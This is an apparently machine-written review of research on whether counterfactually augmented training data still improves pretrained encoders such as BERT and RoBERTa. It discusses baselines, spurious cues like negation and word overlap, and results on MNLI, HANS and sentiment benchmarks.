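# Whether counterfactual data augmentation still helps large pretrained language models

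## What counterfactual augmentation is meant to do, and how its benefit is measured

Counterfactual data augmentation trains a language model on its original training examples together with edited copies of them. To make a copy, a person or a program changes one feature of an example and sets the label to match. This is meant to stop the model from relying on cues that correlate with a label but do not determine it. Researchers disagree about whether the method still helps large models much. Some report that its benefit shrinks, or turns into harm, as the pretrained model gets stronger. Others report steady gains in models with up to billions of parameters. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the benefit.

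Developers pretrain most of the models in question on a large body of general text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a much smaller set of labelled examples from a single task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 model of the same design with more pretraining, are the pretrained encoders in most of the early experiments.

Many of those experiments use natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The two standard datasets are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs, and MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from more varied text. For SNLI, crowdworkers read a description of a scene and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

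People who write sentences in bulk often write a contradiction by adding a negation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it. Such a word is a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and can fail elsewhere. An entailed hypothesis that contains "never" is a cue-breaking example, because the cue points to the wrong label.

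The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the general condition as a factor that carries information about both the text and the label, but whose relationship to the label may not hold outside the training data. Its example is patient records from several hospitals, each with its own writing style and its own rate of a disease. A classifier can use the style to guess the diagnosis, even though style doesn't help tell patients apart within any one hospital.

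### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate the method with a small edit. The premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza." The original hypothesis, or seed example, is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and the label is entailment. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label to contradiction. A training set made this way is called counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

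This edit is label-flipping because it changes the word that determines the label. Every word the editor left alone now appears once under each label, so only the verb distinguishes the two examples. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the same effect in film reviews, where the word "horror" tends to go with a negative verdict. Editors must reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes, so they leave "horror" in place. The word then appears under both labels and no longer predicts either.

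A label-preserving edit changes only a cue that should not affect the label. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested their models on negation by appending "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. A hypothesis that the children are eating something then contains a negation, but its label is still entailment. Label-preserving edits can also be used to create training data. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rewrite clinical notes in the styles of other caregivers while keeping the diagnosis fixed, so that style would stop predicting the diagnosis.

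Label-preserving edits, according to Joshi and He, keep a model from being over-sensitive, meaning that it changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Label-flipping edits counter under-sensitivity, where the model gives the same answer even though the correct one has changed.

Flipping edits can also lead a model to ignore relevant features that the edits leave unchanged. In the example with the children, a simple classifier trained on that pair alone would put all its weight on the verb and none on the number of children, so it would have no basis for rejecting "The three children near the lady are eating something." Joshi and He proved that, for a linear model, editing only some of the features that determine the label can make the model perform worse than no augmentation would. Under their assumptions, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the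 signal, measured by the squared length of the class mean.

A model that identified the decisive words perfectly would not need a spurious cue. Kaushik and colleagues show this in a linear model with one feature that determines the label, one spurious feature, and a hidden common cause that links the two. When the decisive feature is observed exactly, least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of zero. When the decisive feature is observed with noise of variance s, some of its weight shifts to the spurious feature. With every coefficient and every other variance set to one, their formulas reduce to 3/(3 + 2s) for the decisive feature and s/(3 + 2s) for the spurious one. The weights are 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1, and they are equal at s = 3. Label-flipping edits remove the association between the spurious feature and the label, so that feature's weight falls to zero even when the noise remains.

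Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect representations a network learns from limited data act like this noise, though they acknowledge that the analogy is speculative. If it holds, better pretraining would lower s, and a strong model would rely less on the cue even before augmentation.

In 2018, Lu and colleagues used programs to swap gendered words in text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used human editors in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Huang and colleagues published negative results in 2020, and Joshi and He proposed an explanation for the mixed record in 2021. More recently, researchers have used language models for much of the editing, which makes the edits cheap but raises new doubts about their quality.

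### Two baselines and several tests

The augmentation gain is a model's score after training with CAD minus its score after training without it. The baseline model is trained either on the seed examples alone or on a size-matched set, which has as many ordinary examples as there are seeds and edited copies combined.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI seed examples, on an augmented set of 8,300 examples made up of those seeds and their counterfactual edits, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They then tested each model out of domain on MNLI, which has the same task but uses text from different sources. The model trained on the augmented set did better than the one trained on the seeds alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary examples. With the same model, edits and test, whether augmentation appeared to help depended on which baseline it was compared with.

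This is because the sets differ in how varied their language is. Huang and colleagues counted about 21,500 distinct four-word sequences in the seeds, 42,500 in the augmented set and 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size as the augmented one. Several versions of a sentence that differ by a word or two are less varied than the same number of unrelated sentences. Comparing the augmented set with the seeds therefore attributes to the edits a benefit that any additional text might have brought. Comparing it with the ordinary set avoids this, but the augmented set's lower variety can then hide a real effect of the edits on a cue.

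The right baseline depends on the question. Huang and colleagues assume that a crowdworker takes about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. The comparison with the seeds is the practical one when a language model can do the editing for almost nothing and new labelled examples are scarce. A researcher needs the size-matched set to test whether the edits do something that more data would not, and must use the same baseline for weak and strong models to test whether the gain changes with model strength.

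Edits can also make a model worse in ways that an overall gain hides. On the negation test, Huang and colleagues' augmented model did worse than both baselines. They suspect that the editing strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that was already in the seed examples. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns more generally that people or programs that rewrite examples to avoid one shortcut may rely on another.

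The measured benefit can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of baseline. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) tested augmentation on reviews that praise one aspect of a product and fault another. Augmentation raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 87.2% to 88.4%. On counterfactual pairs, where the model has to change its prediction for the edited aspect and keep its predictions for the others, it raised the score from 62.8% to 74.6%. Cruder edits by word substitution added only 1.3 points on the pairs, which suggests that extra data does not fully explain the gain. However, the paper had no size-matched baseline, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the amount of data. Some of it may also come from familiarity with the style of the edits.

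One test of this second sort is the challenge set, a collection of examples that break one known cue. The 2021 survey also distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that flips the true label. These correspond to the two kinds of edit, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

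### What an average score conceals

The same augmentation can appear to help one model a lot and another hardly at all. Suppose, to invent a case, that 10% of a test set consists of cue-breaking examples. A weak model and a strong model both score 95% on the rest. On the cue-breaking examples, the weak model scores 60% and the strong one 92%, and augmentation raises both to 94% without changing anything else.

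| Invented figures, in % | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-breaking tenth, before augmentation | 60 | 92 |
| Cue-breaking tenth, after augmentation | 94 | 94 |
| Other nine tenths, before and after | 95 | 95 |
| Whole test, before augmentation | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| Whole test, after augmentation | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Gain on the whole test, in points | 3.4 | 0.2 |

The gain on the whole test is the gain on the cue-breaking examples multiplied by their share of the test, which is a tenth. The weak model's 34-point gain on those examples therefore adds 3.4 points overall, and the strong model's 2-point gain adds 0.2. The strong model's small overall gain accurately reflects how few errors it had left to fix on the examples in this test.

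Suppose that one type of cue-breaking example makes up only 1% of the test, and that the strong model gets half of that type wrong. This lowers its overall score by half a point, or five wrong answers in a test of 1,000 examples. Nobody would notice, because the sampling error on a score near 95% is about 0.7 points. The strong model could fail this way and still get the 92% it scores on the cue-breaking tenth of the test, or the 94% it reaches there after augmentation.

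A cue is removed if it no longer affects the model's answers, and only masked if it still affects them but the tests in use do not detect this.

Real test sets have groups this small. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split MNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava split one of MNLI's development sets the same way. The hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation, has 87 examples, less than 1% of the set. BERT got 62% of them right and RoBERTa 71%. Getting all 87 right would have raised BERT's overall score by about a third of a percentage point.

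In those two studies, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe what happens when the subset is unlabelled. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of patients and warn that an aggregate score can be falsely reassuring.

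### Why a gain might shrink as models improve

Three explanations could account for a gain that shrinks as models get stronger, and they have quite different implications for whether to keep augmenting.

The strong model may no longer use the cue. The linear analysis gives one reason to expect this, since a model that reads the decisive words more accurately relies less on the cue. Joshi and He give another reason, which is that larger pretrained models generalise better from the few cue-breaking examples already in ordinary training data. In either case, pretraining has already achieved what augmentation was meant to do for that cue, so the edits are unnecessary.

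Alternatively, the score may have no room to rise. *Macro* (2026) tested Gemma3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on topic classification in seven languages. The model averaged 87.8% without fine-tuning, 92.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary examples and 93.1% with counterfactuals added. *Macro* states that fine-tuning "leaves limited room for augmentation". That is plausible for this dataset but less so for the paper's other one, a collection of Bible verses, where counterfactuals raised the average only from 76.9% to 77.2% although almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Even when there is room to improve, counterfactuals will not help if the edits do not address the remaining errors. Both tests used only original inputs, so they cannot show whether the model relied on a cue.

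The test may also lack the examples that would expose a stronger model's reliance on the cue. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that researchers usually split one collection of examples into training and test parts, so any systematic gap in the collection appears in both. A simple but wrong rule can then score well on the test. A weak model fails on common cue-breaking examples, which the test includes. A stronger model may get those right and fail only on rarer types that the test lacks. Its gain from augmentation would then shrink even though it still relied on the cue. Gardner and colleagues propose editing individual test examples and checking whether the model's answers change where they should.

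To distinguish removal from the other two cases, researchers can edit the cue out of examples that contain it, without changing the correct label, and record how far the model's predicted probabilities move. If they don't move over many examples, the model does not use the cue. If they do, the next step is to write new cue-breaking examples. If the model gets the cue-breaking examples in the ordinary test right but fails on the new ones, the ordinary test could not expose its reliance on the cue. If it gets both sets right although its probabilities still shift, accuracy is already too high to show an improvement, and only a harder test or a finer measure can show one.

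Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to rewrite each example without the cue, a program to check that the cue was gone, and a second language model to check that the label still held. They tested ten cues from MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, the stronger model, relied on six of those nine. The other three, all cues for contradiction, had no measurable effect on RoBERTa, so its dependence on them appears to be gone. The tenth cue, an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 in the data, but neither model used it. A cue's strength in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model depends on it.

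They also measured how the gain changed, using methods that reweight or retrain on existing examples instead of adding edited ones. On the 87 neutral pairs with a negation, the best improvement fell from 11.9 points for BERT to 5.8 for RoBERTa. The size of that drop is uncertain, because each example accounts for more than a point and scores varied by several points between training runs. The pattern reversed on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where mentions of a demographic group serve as a cue for toxicity. RoBERTa started lower than BERT on the worst group, at 55.7% against 59.0%, and gained more, about 16 points against 13. Stronger pretraining had weakened some cues for contradiction but not this cue for toxicity.

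In sentiment classification, BERT relied on none of the 13 word cues that could be tested in two sets of film reviews, as measured by the editing test, so debiasing had nothing to remove. Debiasing on one of the sets left accuracy unchanged at about 92%, though that result comes from a single training run. The editing test also has limits. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label, and the edits often removed several cues at once. A shift in the prediction is therefore an upper limit on what any single cue contributes.

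## Human-edited reviews and sentence pairs, from older classifiers to RoBERTa

Most of the early experiments use edited examples from one project, in which Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. Later researchers trained newer encoders on the same examples. This makes the results easier to compare, but any habit of those editors affects all the results.

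### How people edited the examples

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of IMDb film reviews, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They asked two workers to edit each review so that it reversed its verdict, stayed coherent and had no unnecessary changes. Many workers swapped or inserted adjectives. Others put sarcastic quotation marks around praise or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one per review at random. This left 1,707 reviews for training and 488 for testing, each with its edited copy.

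Two workers rarely reversed the sentiment of the same review in the same way. The researchers recorded which word positions each worker had changed, then divided the number that both had changed by the number that either had changed. This overlap averaged about 26%, with 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest. A long review can evidently be reversed in many ways, and one worker uses only a few of them.

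For the sentence pairs, workers kept the premise fixed and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. They then did the same to the premise with the hypothesis fixed, so each seed example has four edited copies. Three other workers checked every label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set has roughly 1,700 seeds and 6,600 edits, which make up the 8,300 examples that Huang and colleagues later used. A worker needed about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence, and the whole project cost $10,778.

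### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on the reviews. A support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier used word counts and ignored word order. A recurrent network without pretraining read the words in sequence, and a second recurrent network used ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations from 2018. The fifth classifier was BERT. The size-matched baseline had about 3,400 ordinary reviews.

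| Accuracy in % | Seeds only, ordinary test | Seeds only, edited test | Size-matched baseline, edited test | CAD, edited test | Augmentation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 91.2 | 43.0 |
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 87.3 | 33.0 |
| Recurrent network | 79.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 92.0 | 32.4 |
| ELMo network | 81.9 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 92.0 | 30.9 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 95.1 | 9.0 |

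The classifiers without pretraining scored close to chance on the edited reviews, with naive Bayes slightly below it. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text included many passages in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

BERT gained less than a third as many points from augmentation as any other model, mostly because it had far fewer errors to correct. CAD removed 65% of BERT's errors on the edited test and between 72% and 83% of the other models' errors, so by this measure the edits were nearly as useful to BERT as to the older models.

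The researchers also deleted the passages that editors had changed and trained the models on the rest of each review. The two word-count classifiers and the plain recurrent network still got 58% to 60% of ordinary test reviews right, so the remaining text contained cues they could use. BERT scored 49%. This suggests that BERT relied less on those cues, although a model whose training was disrupted by the missing passages would also score near 50%.

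Models may also score well on the edited test because the same group of workers wrote the edits for both training and testing. BERT learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, so the edits have a recognisable style. On sentence pairs, it did hardly better than always guessing "edited". Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem.

On Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, the average gain over the size-matched baseline was 12.8 points for the plain recurrent network, 12.4 for naive Bayes, 4.5 for the support vector machine, 4.3 for BERT and 1.7 for the ELMo network. The gain appears to shrink as models improve, but the three tests had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a classifier's general lean towards one label could raise or lower its score.

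In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the tests and repeated the comparison with a slightly different recurrent network. The average gain was 5.7 points for naive Bayes, 5.3 for BERT, 4.1 for the support vector machine and 3.9 for the recurrent network. BERT gained about as much as the older classifiers, so the apparent decline from those classifiers to BERT had depended heavily on the make-up of the tests. Most of BERT's gain came from tweets, where it rose by 10 points, compared with 3.3 on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp.

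Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the comparison to RoBERTa. They averaged accuracy over Amazon, Yelp and SST-2, a set of short film reviews. CAD raised a recurrent network from 62.8% to 70.6%, BERT from 85.4% to 88.4% and RoBERTa from 90.3% to 91.6%. The gain fell from 7.8 points to 3.0 and then to 1.3, but CAD cut errors by 21% for both the recurrent network and BERT, and by 13% for RoBERTa. On SST-2 alone, CAD lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by almost a point. The baseline models were trained on the seeds alone, which was half as much data, so part of each gain may come from the extra data.

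*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a size-matched baseline, trained each model ten times and averaged the results over four outside tests, including tweets. The gain was 1.1 points for a small distilled encoder, 0.9 for BERT, 0.5 for RoBERTa and 0.1 for T5-base, a Google model that generates its answers as text. This order is consistent with better models gaining less, since T5 had the highest score before augmentation and the distilled encoder the lowest. But the differences are tiny, and scores on a single test varied by as much as 2.8 points between runs. RoBERTa gained 2.0 points on tweets and lost 1.8 on Yelp. With an adequate baseline, human edits of film reviews do little for any of these pretrained models, and the data are too noisy to establish whether they do less for the stronger ones.

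### Sentence pairs

Training on edited pairs changed BERT's behaviour much more on natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and it got 77.8% of ordinary test pairs right, 66.1% of pairs with an edited hypothesis and 44.6% of pairs with an edited premise. With the same amount of CAD, it scored 73.5%, 69.6% and 64.6%. Augmentation lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on ordinary pairs and raised it by 20 points on pairs with an edited premise.

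Edited premises are hard because many of SNLI's cues are in the hypothesis, which the edit does not change. A recurrent network trained on the full SNLI dataset without seeing the premises labeled 69% of ordinary pairs correctly. On pairs with an edited premise it scored 15%, well below chance, because the label had changed but the hypothesis was the same. CAD pairs the same hypothesis with several labels, which makes the hypothesis alone a poor guide. With 8,300 training examples, the hypothesis-only network scored 60% on ordinary pairs after ordinary training and 44% after training on CAD. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%, so the edits weakened these cues without eliminating them.

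More ordinary data was an inefficient substitute for CAD on this test. BERT trained on about 500,000 ordinary pairs scored 54.3% on edited premises, ten points below BERT trained on 8,300 CAD examples. On edited hypotheses, the model trained on ordinary pairs scored higher, with 74.3% compared with 69.6%.

These gains might not carry over to text that the editors had never touched. Joshi and He give the clearest report of this failure in a better encoder. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on either ordinary SNLI pairs or CAD, then tested them on MNLI. BERT scored 59.7% with ordinary pairs and 60.2% with CAD, while RoBERTa scored 73.8% with ordinary pairs and 70.0% with CAD. They concluded that CAD seems less beneficial with better pretrained models, which they had expected from work by Tu and colleagues on how larger pretrained models learn from cue-breaking examples.

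The evidence for RoBERTa's loss is stronger than the evidence for BERT's gain. Each score is an average of five runs. BERT's half-point gain is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be zero, while RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is about five times its standard error. Since BERT got no clear benefit and RoBERTa got worse, the experiment does not show a substantial benefit disappearing.

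Huang and colleagues also used RoBERTa and MNLI in a size-matched comparison and found neither a gain nor a loss. They trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard versions, and drew five different samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. For each round of training, they did 20 runs with randomly chosen settings. Because they averaged over more sources of random variation, their null result is probably a better estimate than a loss of 3.8 points.

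Fan et al. and Qiu et al. also tested both encoders on MNLI. Where a paper reports separate scores for the two halves of MNLI's development set, the figures below are averages of the two.

| MNLI accuracy in % | BERT, ordinary | BERT, CAD | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and He | 59.7 | 60.2 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 58.4 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Fan and colleagues (baseline: seeds only) | 54.3 | 63.5 | 67.9 | 71.0 |

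The three papers differ mainly in RoBERTa's score without CAD, which ranges from 67.9% to 73.8%. With CAD, the score is between 70.0% and 71.0% in all three. The obvious cause of Fan and colleagues' low score without CAD is that their baseline had only a fifth as many examples. When they matched the dataset sizes, CAD still generally did better, except with the recurrent network on sentence pairs.

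The three-point difference between Joshi and He's baseline and that of Qiu and colleagues is harder to explain. The choice of ordinary pairs may explain part of it. In a separate experiment with 1,400 training examples, Joshi and He redrew their ordinary sample several times, and the average score on one of their tests fell from 74.9% to 71.4%. A lucky sample could have made the loss from CAD look larger than it was.

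In all three papers, RoBERTa benefited less from CAD than BERT did, by 4.3 points in Joshi and He's experiment, 1.5 in Qiu and colleagues' and 6.1 in Fan and colleagues'. This is reasonable evidence that the better encoder benefits less for these edits and this test, but it comes from a single set of edits.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is also not evidence about size, because BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have nearly the same number of parameters and differ mainly in their pretraining. Joshi and He do not specify which version of RoBERTa they used, though their score with CAD is close to other papers' scores for RoBERTa-base. T5-base has roughly twice as many parameters, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments it gained more from CAD than any other model, rising from 63.9% to 70.9%. Before augmentation, T5 scored lower than RoBERTa on this task despite being larger. The gains were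 more closely related to the models' scores before augmentation than to their size, although BERT started lower than T5 and gained much less.

### More data, and the negation cue

Whether CAD helped RoBERTa also depended on the amount of training data. Joshi and He trained it on increasingly large CAD sets and compared each with an ordinary SNLI set of the same size. Below about 2,000 examples, CAD gave better accuracy on MNLI. Above that, accuracy with CAD levelled off and the ordinary pairs gave better results.

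Joshi and He's explanation is that ordinary pairs keep adding new kinds of relevant differences between sentences, while additional edits mostly repeat kinds the model has already seen. Better pretraining could have a similar effect to more ordinary data, because both give the model other ways to learn what it would learn from the edits.

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) found a similar result for yes-or-no reading questions, where edited questions were worthwhile as long as they cost less to produce than new ones.

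Qiu and colleagues' work with T5 is a partial exception to the learning curve. With a modified training method, T5 reached 71.4% on MNLI from 8,300 CAD examples, compared with 70.6% from 20,000 ordinary pairs. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.4% as they increased the number of edits per seed from one to four. Variety may explain this gain, since the four edits change different sentences and aim at different labels. Quantity may also explain it, since the training set grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples.

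The edits lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on tests of one cue, negation. Joshi and He gave it the negation test that Huang and colleagues had used, and accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary training and 49.6% with CAD. Because the phrase that this test adds to each hypothesis is artificial, they also collected real MNLI pairs that had a negation in the hypothesis but were not contradictions. Accuracy on these fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

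Joshi and He found the cause in the data. Among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, a larger share were contradictions in CAD than in the seeds. An editor turning an entailment into a contradiction with as few changes as possible will often insert "not". The instruction to edit minimally was supposed to keep spurious cues balanced across labels, but it encouraged editors to strengthen this one. Huang and colleagues had suspected this from their scores, and the counts support them.

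### Why edits might hurt a better encoder

Joshi and He attribute the weak results on MNLI to incomplete edits, which teach a model to ignore the relevant features that editors left alone. The harm should depend on what the encoder could have learned without the edits. Suppose editors always change the verb, as in the pair about the children eating a pizza, and never the number. A weak encoder may be unable to learn from a few thousand ordinary pairs that "three children" contradicts "two children". Edits that make number look irrelevant then do it no harm, and it still benefits from relying less on spurious cues. A strong encoder might need only a handful of ordinary pairs to learn to compare numbers, but training on the edits makes it less likely to do so. It also benefits less from the edits if it already relied less on spurious cues.

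Fan and colleagues, who call the problem myopia, give a formula for how far a linear classifier's weights depart from those of an ideal classifier that uses every determining feature and no spurious one. Under ordinary training, the departure grows with the squared weight on the spurious features divided by the squared weight on all the determining features. Under CAD, it grows with the squared weight on the unedited determining features divided by the squared weight on the edited ones. CAD is better when the second ratio is smaller than the first.

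Some invented numbers show how a better encoder could reverse the outcome. If the squared weights are 4 for the edited features, 1 for the unedited ones and 2 for the spurious ones, the ratio is 2/5 for ordinary training and 1/4 for CAD, so CAD is better. If the encoder then uses the unedited features more and the spurious ones less, with squared weights of 2 and 1, the ratio drops to 1/6 for ordinary training and rises to 1/2 for CAD, so ordinary training is better. Fan and colleagues do not apply the formula to stronger encoders, and they acknowledge that its assumptions are idealised.

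They do use it to argue that CAD should work better for reviews than for sentence pairs, because fewer features determine a review's sentiment and editors can cover most of them. Their main results don't show this, since RoBERTa gained more on MNLI (3.1 points) than on reviews (1.3). But the two gains are not really comparable, because CAD made the sentence-pair training set five times as large as the seeds alone and only doubled the review set.

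Joshi and He tested the argument by training RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time. Each training set had 700 seeds and 700 edited copies, and the baseline was an ordinary set of the same size. Training on edits that replaced single words with others of the same grammatical type raised accuracy on that kind of edit from 75.2% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 69.9% on edits that changed a number or quantity, as expected if the argument is right. Training on edits that only inserted words lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%, though that test had just 80 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the training set included more kinds of edit but stayed at 1,400 examples.

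Joshi and He also built sets of 7,000 examples in which only a tenth were edits, all of one kind. Models trained on these did about as well as the baseline on kinds of edit they had not seen, apparently because the ordinary pairs kept the unedited features useful. Adding a few edits to a large ordinary dataset is therefore much less risky than training on equal parts edits and seeds.

These experiments used only RoBERTa, so they support the claim that narrow edits make a model neglect other features, but not that a better encoder loses more. A noise experiment by Kaushik and colleagues is more relevant to the second claim because it covered several models. They replaced words in the training reviews with random ones, either in the passages that editors had changed or in the rest of the text. When they replaced all of the unedited text, accuracy on Yelp rose by 1.5 points for the support vector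 machine, which uses word counts, and fell by 13.6 for BERT. The unedited text had not helped the support vector machine outside film reviews, but BERT had apparently learned something from it that carried over. Training that makes a model ignore this text would then reduce BERT's accuracy more.

That reading has two weaknesses. First, random words also ruin a sentence's grammar, which affects BERT but not a model that counts words. Second, the pattern did not hold in an older collection of reviews, where people had highlighted the decisive passages instead of editing them. When noise replaced the rest of the text, the support vector machine lost 14.6 points on Yelp, while Longformer, an encoder for long documents, gained 3.9.

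Fan and colleagues examined individual mistakes RoBERTa made on SST-2. After training on CAD, it tended to misclassify sentences whose sentiment depends on their structure. One of their examples calls a film predictable and then credits it with style and some depth. RoBERTa trained on the original reviews classified it as positive with a probability of 0.99, while the version trained on CAD classified it as narrowly negative. The editors had mostly changed words and left sentence structure alone, so this is the kind of mistake to expect if the argument is right. However, the researchers chose the examples themselves and gave only five.

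In the same paper, Fan and colleagues also trained the models on automatically edited reviews from *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis* (Yang, 2021). Average accuracy outside IMDb fell by 3.8 points for the recurrent network, 4.2 for BERT and 8.7 for RoBERTa. Faulty edits or wrong labels are a more likely cause of RoBERTa's larger drop than the best encoder simply having the most to lose. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews also fell, from 88.0% to 61.7%, which narrow edits alone would hardly explain.

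### Changing the training method

If training on CAD makes a model ignore useful text, a different training objective might prevent this. Under the usual objective, the model only has to label an example and its edited copy correctly, and the edited words are the easiest way to tell the two apart. Qiu and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Each example's representation must now differ from those of all the examples in its training batch that have another label. Most of these examples differ from it in many words, which encourages the model to use the rest of the sentence. Qiu and colleagues also put each example in the same batch as its edited copies.

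This raised RoBERTa's MNLI score with CAD from 70.6% to 72.0%, above the 70.8% it reached with ordinary pairs. Much of the improvement came from the contrastive loss rather than the edits. When Qiu and colleagues trained RoBERTa with a contrastive loss on ordinary pairs and paraphrases of them, made by translating sentences into another language and back, it scored 71.5%. The full method with CAD beat this stronger baseline by 0.5 points for RoBERTa, 3.2 for BERT and 6.7 for T5. Better training helped all three models use the edits, but RoBERTa still gained less from them than BERT.

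Keeping examples and their edits in the same batch raised RoBERTa's score on the negation test from 45.8% to 54.4%, slightly above the 52.5% it had reached without CAD. The same change raised BERT's score by less than a point. Some of the drop in RoBERTa's negation score with CAD therefore came from how the researchers batched the data.

### Whether RoBERTa had stopped using the cues

The negation test suggests that RoBERTa still relies on the cues that CAD is supposed to remove, even though CAD raises its MNLI accuracy only slightly or lowers it. The test adds "and false is not true" to MNLI examples, which should barely change the score of a model that ignores irrelevant negation. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 70.8% on MNLI and 52.5% on the negation test, a drop of 18 points. BERT was much less accurate overall but dropped by about the same amount,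 17 points.

Some of that drop may come from the oddness of the added phrase rather than its negation. A companion test adds "and true is true", which is just as odd but contains no negation. With this phrase, RoBERTa's score fell 9 points and BERT's fell 8, so about half of the drop in both encoders seems to come from the negation. After training on CAD, the negation phrase lowered RoBERTa's score by 25 points and BERT's by 24.

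Word overlap is a second cue that RoBERTa still relied on after training on CAD. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on the non-entailment examples in HANS, a challenge set in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. RoBERTa got fewer than 10% of them right, whether it had trained on ordinary pairs or on CAD. Huang and colleagues saw scores below 3% on examples of this type and left them out of their detailed results. Random guessing would have got half of them right, so RoBERTa must have been treating shared words as a sign of entailment almost every time. Joshi and He also found that the edits had strengthened this cue, because entailments made up a larger share of the high-overlap pairs in CAD than in the seeds. RoBERTa's average score on MNLI, which CAD did not improve, did not reveal this reliance on word overlap.

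## The word-overlap cue and the few examples that break it

The RoBERTa models that failed on HANS had trained on only 8,300 sentence pairs. The same kind of encoder gets about half of HANS's cue-breaking examples right after training on MNLI's 393,000 pairs, although nobody edited MNLI to weaken the word-overlap cue. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) traced this kind of improvement to a small minority of training examples in which high overlap does not mean entailment. Better pretraining lets a model learn more from these examples, which provides some of the benefit of augmentation.

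### HANS and PAWS

The cue probably comes from the way people write hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that crowdworkers reuse the premise's words to save effort when they need an entailed sentence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label among the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis drops, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a dropped negation means contradiction, and still predict entailment from overlap everywhere else.

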